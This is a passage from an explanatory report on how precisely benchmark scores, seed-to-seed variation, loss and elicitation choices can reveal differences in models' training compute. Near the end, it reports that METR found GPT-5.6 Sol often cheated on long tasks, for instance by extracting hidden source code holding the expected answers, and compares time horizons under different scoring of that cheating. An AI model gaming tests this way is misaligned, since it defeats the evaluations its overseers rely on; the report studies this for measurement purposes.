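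The questions also have to be independent, and in many large benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for groups of related questions. Allowing for them made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. In effect, DROP has about 1,030 independent questions and MGSM about 710.

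Error bars that ignore the grouping are therefore too small, and Miller thinks this is likely true of the reading-comprehension intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report. If the same threefold inflation applied to the gap between two models, a tester who believed that the false-alarm rate was 5% would in fact raise a false alarm in about half of all comparisons between equal models. The ratio of 1.5x that 5,000 questions seemed to promise would be 3.2x. (Pairing may remove some of the inflation, since two models can stumble over the same passage.)

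### A real pair: Llama 3.1-70B and 405B

The two larger Llama 3.1 models are a fair test of these methods because they share a training recipe and Epoch AI has compute figures for both (7.9 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP). At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 4.8x ratio should produce a gap of 8.2 points on GPQA Diamond. The measured gap is a little smaller, at 6 points (45% against 51%).

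Whether 6 points is significant depends on what the "accuracy std" column in Epoch AI's table means. The column, which is not defined, lists 2.3 points for the 70B model and 3.1 for the 405B model. Other entries show that these aren't standard errors. Llama 3.1-8B scored 25%, and the standard error of that score on 198 questions can't exceed 3.1 points, yet the column lists 4.1. Llama 2-70B also scored 25%, but its entry is only 0.6, far too small to cover the sampling error from 198 questions.

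The column is more likely to show how much a model's score varied between repeated runs of the same test. Epoch AI says it runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. A spread estimated from 16 runs is uncertain by almost a fifth, so an occasional value could plausibly exceed the theoretical ceiling. A model that gives nearly the same answers every time would be expected to have a spread of 0.6 points. Llama 2-70B ran on vLLM, a program for serving models, and Wang separately noticed that Llama models on vLLM gave less varied answers than they should have, probably because of faulty settings.

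On this reading, the column measures answer noise alone. Averaging 16 runs divides that noise by four, which leaves a standard error of about 1 point for the gap. The 405B model's lead is about six standard errors, so the model is almost certainly better on these 198 questions. Its lead may not hold on a new set of questions, because the standard error leaves out question noise.

A later analysis by Epoch AI gives standard errors calculated by Miller's method, which covers both kinds of noise. Mistral Large 2 is the nearest match in score, at 51.3% with a standard error of 2.7 points. Applying that standard error to both Llama models gives the following results.

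| Test | Standard error of the gap (points) | Size of the 6-point gap in standard errors | Compute ratios consistent with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.75x–13x |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.1x–8.7x |

The last column converts the 95% interval for the gap into a compute ratio, assuming 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. With totals only, the gap isn't significant, and the data are consistent with the 405B model having had less compute. With pairing, the gap is probably significant, as long as the two models' average scores on each question have a correlation above about 0.36. Even then, the result is close to the significance threshold, and the published scores are rounded, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points. Epoch AI publishes logs of its GPQA Diamond runs, including the score for each answer, so readers could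 replace the assumed correlation with a measured one.

For planning purposes, GPQA Diamond with 16 runs and pairing has a standard error of 2.7 points, enough to detect a ratio of about 4.3x. If the split between question and answer noise were as favorable as on MATH500, it could detect 2.6x. Both are much better than the 6.7x detectable from a single run, but neither would reliably catch a state that had used twice its compute allowance.

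When a test has this little power, a finding of no significant difference is also hard to interpret. The same Epoch AI analysis compared eight models' self-reported GPQA Diamond scores with Epoch AI's own measurements and found no significant differences. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported score exceeded Epoch AI's measurement by the most, 2.8 points. But with a standard error of 2.8 points, only a gap of about 5.5 points or more would have been significant, which is equivalent to a 2.9-fold difference in compute. Likewise, an inspector who finds no significant gap between two models has not shown that they were trained with equal compute.

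### What combining benchmarks gains

If GPQA Diamond is too short, evaluators can add other benchmarks. Using four equally precise benchmarks with independent errors instead of one halves the standard error, but benchmarks are rarely equally precise. If one benchmark measures capability with five times the error of another, it should get one twenty-fifth of the other's weight, and including it reduces the combined error by only 2%. Nearly saturated benchmarks are often this imprecise.

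Errors on different benchmarks are not independent either. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures a benchmark's noise by how far real scores scatter around the score that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts. That scatter comes partly from the finite number of questions and partly from each model's particular strengths, such as Claude's on SWE-bench Verified. A second coding benchmark would probably favor Claude as well, so averaging the two wouldn't remove the advantage.

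Correlations between benchmarks roughly indicate the size of this problem. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Most of this correlation reflects the general capability that the tester wants to measure. But the extra 0.11 within a category suggests that benchmarks on the same subject share something besides general capability.

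Suppose, for simplicity, that 68% of the variation in a benchmark's scores reflects general capability, 11% reflects skill in the subject and 21% is peculiar to that benchmark. The last two make up the unwanted variance, which is 0.32 for one benchmark. Averaging ten benchmarks from ten subjects reduces it to 0.032, but averaging ten from one subject reduces it only to 0.131, because they all share the 0.11 from subject skill. Ten mathematics benchmarks would then reduce unwanted variance about as much as 2.4 benchmarks from different subjects, and no number of them would match three. The percentages come from medians of rank correlations, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, but there is a ceiling whenever benchmarks share a subject.

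### What the ECI can separate

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, though a model needs only four scores to be included. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, such as from different levels of thinking effort, the index keeps the highest. This slightly favors models that people have tested more often. If answer noise is 2 points, the highest score from four equally good settings will be about 2 points too high on average.

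Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for nearly every model on its capabilities index. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), and its successor o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The widths of these intervals determine the smallest training-compute ratio that the index could separate at this level.

1. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard errors. The widths of 2.80 and 3.17 points therefore imply standard errors of 0.85 and 0.96.
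2. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.85² + 0.96²), or 1.29 points.
3. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of 3.6 ECI points. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is a ratio of 2.5x.

The smallest detectable compute ratio falls from 3.5x to 2.0x as the slope rises from 6.6 to 12.1 points, the range across model families. The measured gap of 4.4 points is 3.4 standard errors, so o3 is clearly the more capable model. But the gap shouldn't be read as a threefold difference in compute, because o3 also had more than ten times as much reinforcement learning.

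Most pairs are harder to separate than o1 and o3.

| Pair | Gap (ECI points) | Standard error of the gap | Smallest detectable ratio (range across slopes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 2.5x (2.0x–3.5x) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.7x (3.7x–11x) |
| Llama 3.1-70B and 405B | 3.5 | 2.9 | 7.4x (4.6x–16x) |

An index of 59 benchmarks separates the Llama pair no better than GPQA Diamond alone. The gap between the two models is only 1.2 standard errors, even though their training compute differs by a factor of 4.8. The intervals for the strongest models of mid-2026 are about twice as wide as those for o1 and o3.

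These calculations treat each model's error as independent, which may be too pessimistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale and have no intervals, so every other model's interval describes uncertainty relative to those two. Wang warns against using such error bars to compare pairs of models. Two similar models can be easy to rank against each other even when both are hard to place relative to a distant reference. Epoch AI refits the index on 500 resampled versions of its data, and the spread of the difference between two models across those versions would give the error of the gap directly. The normal approximation also ignores that the intervals are lopsided (o1's extends 1.7 points down and 1.1 up).

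Even so, the order of neighboring models on a leaderboard is weak evidence of which is better. In Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026, the ten highest-scoring models ranged from Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 to Gemini 3.7 Flash at 157.1. None of the nine gaps between neighbors was significant, assuming the models' errors were independent. The largest, 2.2 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, was just under one standard error and would be significant only if the two models' errors had a correlation of nearly 0.8 or higher. The gap between first and tenth place was 5.4 points, or 2.3 standard errors. If those two models differed only in training compute, that gap would correspond to a compute ratio of 3.8x.

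## How much do results differ when the same training is repeated?

If Meta trained Llama 3.1-70B again with the same recipe and compute, it would get a slightly different model with slightly different scores. The error bars on a finished model's scores leave out this run-to-run variance, so the tester has to allow for it separately before attributing a difference in scores to compute.

### Why two runs of one recipe diverge

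The random seed, a number from which the computer generates its random choices, sets the model's starting weights (the initialization) and the order of the training data. After each batch of data, the training program adjusts the weights in a direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a small early difference affects every later step. Changing the initialization or the data order usually gives a model that is about as good overall but makes different mistakes.

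Scores also depend on when training stops. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Scores go up and down from one checkpoint to the next even late in training, when the model is barely improving. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested 465 models on 30 benchmarks. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one run, the score of a model with about a billion parameters varied within a 1.7-point range on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Stopping slightly earlier could have raised or lowered the published score by a point for almost the same compute.

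### What repeated pre-training runs show

The largest set of repeats, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), comprises 50 training runs of very small models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used about 300 billion tokens, and each seed changed both the initialization and the data order. Runs of the same size had mostly consistent accuracy but often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a test with four equally popular options, two runs would then pick the same option about 62% of the time.

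Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, the largest size in the set, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated a larger run, training ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. They changed only the initialization and kept the data order fixed. The table gives results for six of their 13 benchmarks. The last column is the standard error due to the finite number of questions, calculated from their confidence intervals.

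| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error from finite questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
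| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The median spread over all 13 benchmarks is 0.57 points. The spread also depends on the format of the test. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it was 0.57 points when the models picked a letter and 0.22 points when they compared the text of the possible answers. The models were still scoring at chance when picking letters.

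These experiments probably understate the full variation between runs, because they keep the data order fixed.

### Which part of the spread more questions can remove

Some of the spread between seeds is question noise, because two equally able models get different questions wrong. The standard errors for finished models already include this noise. The rest is a real difference in ability, which would remain even if the tester asked every question in the pool.

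We can roughly separate the two using the table. If all ten models were equally able and differed only through independent chance errors, the spread between them should be no larger than the standard error in the last column. On COPA the spread is about half that size, so chance errors could explain all of it. On Big-Bench Hard it is 0.87 points, which exceeds the limit of 0.55. The excess, √(0.87² − 0.55²), is about 0.7 points per run, and adding more questions of the same kind would not remove it.

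Heineman and colleagues found the same limit when they varied the length of several benchmarks. All of them improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. Scores on the longest, AutoBencher, varied the most between checkpoints, even though it has more than 30,000 questions, which a language model generated. Scores on a sample of only 300 questions from ARC-Easy, an easier set of school science questions, varied less than scores on all of AutoBencher.

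This lasting variation matters more when the question noise is small. The next table adds 0.7 points of lasting variation per run, or about 1 point for the gap between two runs, to the errors for GPQA Diamond and for longer tests like it. It assumes scores near 50% and the same slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Test | Smallest detectable ratio, finished models only | Smallest detectable ratio, with variation between runs |
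|---|---|---|
| 198 questions, 16 tries each | 4.3x | 4.7x |
| 5,000 questions, one try each | 1.5x | 1.9x |
| Unlimited questions | approaches 1x | 1.7x |

Variation between training runs hardly matters on GPQA Diamond, because the test is so short that question noise is much larger. With one try per question, variation between runs becomes the larger error at about 2,500 questions. The 0.7-point figure comes from a different benchmark and from much smaller models than are usually tested on GPQA Diamond, so the 1.7x floor is only illustrative.

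### Averages over many benchmarks

Scores from repeated runs differ much less when they are averaged over a suite of benchmarks. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had completed 90% of its training and finished the run three times, each time on different data. The model's average scores over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On single benchmarks, the standard deviation was as high as 0.9 points. If the errors on the ten benchmarks were independent, the average would be expected to have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, so the observed 0.1 is not surprising.

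The estimated standard deviation is still likely to be too low for complete repeats, because the three runs shared their initialization and the first 90% of their data and so had little time to diverge. An estimate from three runs is also imprecise, and the usual 95% interval here extends up to about 0.6 points.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full repeat. It tests whether models learn faster after a short warm-up on artificial sequences. The control models had a warm-up on ordinary text instead, which added only 5% to their training, so a control model and a model with no warm-up are almost two runs of one recipe. At 500 million parameters, the paper compares the two on four mixtures of training data. Their ten-benchmark averages differed by −0.6, −0.2, −0.2 and +0.5 points, even after averaging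 over several checkpoints. A typical gap of 0.43 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for each run, three times the figure from Gao and colleagues. On COPA alone, one of the gaps was 4.5 points.

To convert these spreads into compute ratios, the tester needs a slope for models of this size. Gao and colleagues also trained their model on 240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion. This took 1.5 times the compute and raised the average by 1.0 point, which is equivalent to 5.7 points per tenfold increase in compute. The table uses this slope and the steeper one from GPQA Diamond. The standard deviation of the gap between two runs is √2 times that of one run, and the multiplier is again 2.8.

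| Measure | Standard deviation per run (points) | Ratio at 12 points per tenfold | Ratio at 5.7 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-benchmark average, last tenth repeated | 0.1 | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Ten-benchmark average, near-repeats | 0.3 | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| Median of Madaan's 13 benchmarks | 0.57 | 1.5x | 2.5x |
| COPA | 2.15 | 5.1x | 32x |

A typical single benchmark can therefore detect a ratio of about 1.5x to 2.5x between two runs of the same recipe, and a suite average can detect about 1.1x to 1.6x. The lower slope is fairer for these suites, but it rests on a single pair of models, and a gap of 1.0 point is not large compared with the variation between runs.

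### Fine-tuning and post-training

Repeats of later training stages can differ by much more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek by training a small set of added weights. They repeated one configuration with three different seeds and tested each resulting model on 1,000 questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The margin of error due to the limited number of questions was only ±3.4 points.

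The three scores look more like two good runs and a failed one than like ordinary scatter. In the failed run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and the logic score was about 20 points lower. If this spread were typical, the smallest detectable gap between two runs would be 17 points, or a compute ratio of 28x at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. But a developer who saw the failed result would probably discard the model and train it again, so released models should vary less than random repeats do. Their scores should also be biased upward, because developers keep their lucky runs.

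The two researchers also calculated how many runs of each recipe they would have needed for a comparison with 90% power, and it was more than their budget allowed. Detecting the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

When an AI agent does the post-training, the recipe can change from one run to the next. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code five rounds to find data online and fine-tune a small model. When the same agent did the task twice, its two selections of datasets had a Jaccard index of 0.24 (the number of datasets in both selections divided by the number in at least one). If the selections were the same size, they shared fewer than two in five of their datasets.

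The stopping point also affected scores. The team repeated each Claude Code configuration with three training seeds and averaged the results. Models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% across five subjects after the last round, compared with 46.9% after the round with the best results on the agent's own practice tests. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a tester would read that difference as a compute ratio of nearly 1.6x.

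### How far small-model results carry over

Almost nobody repeats a frontier run, because ten repeats at 10^25 FLOP would use as much compute as one run at 10^26. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs each took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of 10^25. Repeats are rare even at that scale. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters but repeated only two configurations, both at 3 billion.

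Variation between checkpoints can serve as a guide to variation between runs, and measuring it takes only one run. To test this, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with about a billion parameters, ten with different initializations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between the last checkpoints also varied a lot between runs. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in initialization noise and 86% of those in data-order noise. The noise between checkpoints and the noise between runs may still differ in size.

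The team then measured checkpoint noise in OLMo 2, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints as a percentage of the average score.

| Benchmark | 1B (2 × 10^22 FLOP) | 7B (1.6 × 10^23) | 13B (3.9 × 10^23) | 32B (1.2 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
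| MMLU Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| HumanEval | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |

Relative noise falls or stays level as the models grow. In mathematics and programming, part of the fall occurs only because larger models score higher, so the same number of points is a smaller percentage of the score. The noise in points may be fairly constant. In their own runs, Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between seeds changed little as scores rose. For a model scoring 50%, relative noise of 3.7% is still 1.9 points.

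MMLU did not follow the trend. Its noise was 1.0% at 1B, 2.3% at 7B and 0.6% at 13B, and one bad checkpoint probably caused the jump at 7B. When the team estimated the noise from random sets of five checkpoints, the estimate was roughly right 83% of the time, which is how often five checkpoints drawn from 30 would miss a single bad one. A tester who happened to use that checkpoint would have been misled, whether the fault lay in the model or in the test.

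The best guess is therefore that two frontier models trained with the same recipe would differ about as much as two small ones do, usually by less than 1 point on a long benchmark. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the table used about an eighth of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate also covers only pre-training, while the largest spreads come from fine-tuning.

### Whether loss does better

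Loss should be more sensitive than benchmark accuracy, because it changes with every small shift in the model's probabilities, while accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right. Heineman and colleagues compared the two on the same benchmarks. They calculated the loss on each correct answer in bits per byte, meaning bits of surprise divided by the answer's length in bytes. For each measure, they divided the spread of results among 25 models trained on different data by the noise between checkpoints.

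For the average of all 30 benchmarks, this signal-to-noise ratio rose from 10.0 with ordinary scoring to 31.5 with bits per byte. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems that small models almost never solve, it rose from 1.9 to 88.6. If compute affects both measures in proportion to that spread, a suite that could detect a 2x compute ratio with ordinary scoring could detect about 1.25x with bits per byte. When the team used small models to predict a larger one's results, bits per byte gave the smaller error on 73% of benchmarks but the larger error on the rest.

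Madaan and colleagues also found that continuous measures such as loss were steadier, but their ratio divides the average result by the noise, so it can be high even when a test is useless. On MMLU, the probability their models gave to an answer varied so little between seeds that the ratio was 348, while the models were still answering no better than chance.

Loss can also distinguish models that benchmark scores cannot. Gao and colleagues tested a training method in which the model sees each document's web address before its text. With 160 billion tokens, this method averaged 56.7 on the ten benchmarks, the same as ordinary training with 240 billion, so a tester with only those scores would have found no difference in compute. But the model trained on more data had a clearly lower loss, by about 0.03 nats per token. The loss still reflected the compute because this method raised the scores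 without lowering the loss. Other changes to the training recipe, such as better data, may well improve both.

The smallest compute ratio that loss can detect depends on how much loss varies between repeated runs. Across Madaan and colleagues' ten models, loss on HumanEval's correct programs averaged 0.219, with a standard deviation of 0.0018, or 0.8% of the mean. On GSM8K's correct answers, the standard deviation was 6.6% of the mean. Both are small sets of short answers, so loss averaged over millions of tokens of ordinary text should vary less. The following example assumes a standard deviation of 0.002 nats between runs, which is a guess.

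1. The gap between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.002, or 0.0028 nats.
2. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable gap of 0.0079 nats.
3. At 10^25 FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla law puts the reducible loss at 0.0945 nats, so the gap is 8.4% of it.
4. Reducible loss shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178. Removing 8.4% of it takes 1.6 times the compute.

The smallest detectable compute ratio falls to 1.3x if the standard deviation between repeated runs is 0.001 nats, and rises to 3.7x if it is 0.005 nats. Many benchmark suites can detect ratios smaller than 3.7x. The smallest detectable ratio also rises with scale.

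| Training compute of the smaller model (FLOP) | Smallest detectable ratio, 0.002 nats per run | Smallest detectable ratio, 0.001 nats per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.15x | 1.07x |
| 10^24 | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 10^25 | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 10^26 | 2.1x | 1.4x |

Like the earlier loss figures, these ratios assume that both developers split their compute the same way. They also assume that the variation between runs does not change with scale.

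### What a tester needs to measure loss

Anyone who holds the weights can measure loss on a text of their choice. Others can do so only if the developer's interface returns token probabilities for text they supply.

The text must also be absent from both models' training data, because a model predicts passages it was trained on unusually well, which makes its loss too low. Using recently written or private documents reduces this risk. The mixture of subjects also matters, because a model trained on more computer code will have a lower loss on code whatever its total compute. Getting enough text is easier. If the difference between two models' losses varied by 0.5 nats from token to token, a million independent tokens would measure the average difference to within about 0.0005 nats.

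Loss per token is not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. A tokenizer, the program that makes this division, may pack more text into each token, which leaves the model fewer but harder predictions. If one tokenizer packs in just 1% more, a loss of 1.9 nats per token rises by about 0.019 nats with no change in the quality of the model. That is more than the 0.011 nats that a doubling of compute removes at 10^25 FLOP. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens corrects for this:

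**bits per byte = total loss in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)**

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. At 4.5 bytes per token, a loss of 1.9 nats per token is 0.61 bits per byte.

No such correction exists for post-training. The scaling law describes models before post-training, which changes their loss on ordinary text by an amount that depends on the method. At 10^25 FLOP, a loss increase of only 0.012 nats would make a model appear to have used half its real compute. Reinforcement learning adds a second problem, because its compute may not improve the prediction of ordinary text at all.

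A clean comparison therefore needs both base models, the versions saved before post-training began. A developer has its own base models, and some companies publish theirs. A rival's deployed product is normally the post-trained version. An inspector could ask for the base model under an agreement, but would then need proof that the product came from it.

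## How far do prompts, tools and thinking time move a model's score?

A tester also has to choose the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, how much of its earlier work it can see and how long it may think. These choices are called elicitation. Most errors from them are biases, so repeating the test doesn't remove them. A badly chosen prompt that lowers a model's score by 5 points will lower it by about 5 points every time.

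A bias that affects both models equally cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other, so only the difference in bias distorts the comparison. Wang treats prompt format and answer extraction (the rule for finding the final answer in a response) as further sources of answer noise, which a tester can measure by varying them and rerunning the test. This works for prompts because the tester can draw many wordings at random and average over them. It works less well for tools and thinking time, where there are few sensible options and each may suit one developer's models better.

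### Prompt wording and format

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points by changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and capital letters. Larger models were sensitive too. The formats that worked well for one model were only weakly related to those that worked well for another, so giving every model the same prompt did not make a comparison fair. According to Sadrieh's review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks in 2024 and found that rewording the instructions changed which models scored highest.

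Some of this sensitivity came from the marking. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 different prompts. On ARC-Challenge, the school science test, they first marked the open models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the written answers instead, Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. With this method, the standard deviation was 2 points or less for all seven models.

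The improvement was smaller on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, the better marking raised the average rank correlation between prompts for four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the models' order still depended heavily on the prompt. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of those questions, only 52% of them got the same mark with all 12 prompts.

Unusual prompt formats can still lower a score sharply. Many tests show the model a few worked examples before the question, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the examples. On the knowledge test MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". Those were the highest and lowest scores across 30 characters, and the standard deviation was 8.8 points. Llama 3.1-70B's scores varied at least as much as the 8B model's. By choosing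 the character, the team could put any of the three small open models it compared in first place.

Measurements on newer models mostly show smaller effects, though they don't agree.

- Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, put 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test to eight reasoning models with three prompts: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores that close to the ceiling have little room to move, but two small models that scored around 60% moved by only 1.3 and 1.5 points.
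- *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which includes GPT-5.2, puts the typical deviation from a model's average at 2 to 4 points.
- *Brittlebench* (2026) reports a loss of about 2% on MMLU for Claude Opus 4.5 from typing errors alone. It concludes that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones, and that the variation is enough to reorder leaderboards.
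- *The Wording Effect* (2026) gives an average span of 74.7 points across valid rephrasings, for eight models on three benchmarks. A span between extremes grows with the number of phrasings tried, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one ordinary change.

With sound marking, ordinary rewording of a prompt probably now shifts scores by between 1 and 4 points, down from tens of points. The evidence for this fall is indirect, because these experiments used different tasks and kinds of rewording. Short tests can also exaggerate the effect of rewording. On a 77-question law test, one of Ku's small models went from 53% to 70% as the prompt changed, but the difference disappeared on the 1,037 questions.

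Sadrieh found that, across four models, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the prompt and the example. A wording that hurts on one question may help on another, and many of these effects cancel out over a long test, which is one reason averages can be steadier than individual answers.

The next table converts the remaining shifts into compute ratios, using GPQA Diamond's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute and ignoring every other error. It assumes that prompts affect the two models independently. The weak correlation in Sclar's data supports this assumption.

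| Standard deviation between prompts, per model | One prompt | Average of 4 prompts | Average of 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (good marking) | 2.1x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 3 points (argument classification) | 9.8x | 3.1x | 1.8x |
| 8.8 points (separators, GPT-4o) | over 100x | 28x | 5.3x |

A tester who already plans 16 tries per question can use a different prompt for each try, so using 16 prompts need not require more runs than using one.

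### Tools and memory

In many newer tests, a model carries out a long task instead of answering a question. The model runs inside a harness (also called a scaffold), software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. Epoch AI describes the effect of scaffolds on such tests as huge.

The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of deleting them (compaction). The score on the public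 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it also uses these settings in its own products.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found an even larger effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning and compacts long conversations. Both scores were published on the same day. The results at each level of reasoning effort show how the harness and thinking time interact.

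| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness adds 36 points at maximum effort, with no change to the model's weights. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points with the first harness and by 3 points with the second.

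No one has published how ARC-AGI-3 scores rise with training compute, so the 36 points can't be reliably converted into a training-compute ratio. They would correspond to a 60x increase if scores rose 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, but only 3x if scores rose 70 points, the estimate for the steepest part of a competition mathematics test.

Comparing scores from different harnesses produces even worse errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many launch reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's came from a different one. The mixed comparison gave a gap of 92 points, while the like-for-like gap is 55.

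### One model, three time horizons

How the tester scores rule-breaking can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR obtained three results from the same data:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours).
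- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating (13 to 11,400 hours).
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It also believes prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester using the same rule might get a different time horizon.

The relation that Ho and colleagues fitted between time horizon and capability, C, turns the gap between the first two figures into a compute ratio:

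**time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)**

1. The ratio of the horizons is 71 / 11.3, or 6.28. Its natural logarithm is 1.84, and the constant 4.58 cancels.
2. Dividing by 3.69 gives a capability gap of 0.498 units.
3. Dividing by 0.168, the average Llama slope, gives 2.97.
4. The compute ratio is e^2.97, or about 19x.

The answer ranges from 12x to 64x with the slopes of the separate Llama families. All of these figures extrapolate an older fit, and the horizon data came from an earlier version of METR's tests. The strongest model in Ho's table of examples was GPT-5, for which the formula gives a horizon of about 3 hours. The result also looks too large to be a real difference in ability, because a gap of 0.498 units is about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the ten best models in September 2026 were within 5.4 points of each other.

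Even with a fixed rule on cheating, the range would still be wide. METR's first interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which is a 29x difference in compute by the same steps.

### Thinking time in place of training

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. A hard problem may need more steps than that, and writing out intermediate results lets the model use them in later steps. Ku measured the benefit by switching off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning. Both models had scored about 98% or 99% with thinking on, so the share of wrong answers rose several-fold.

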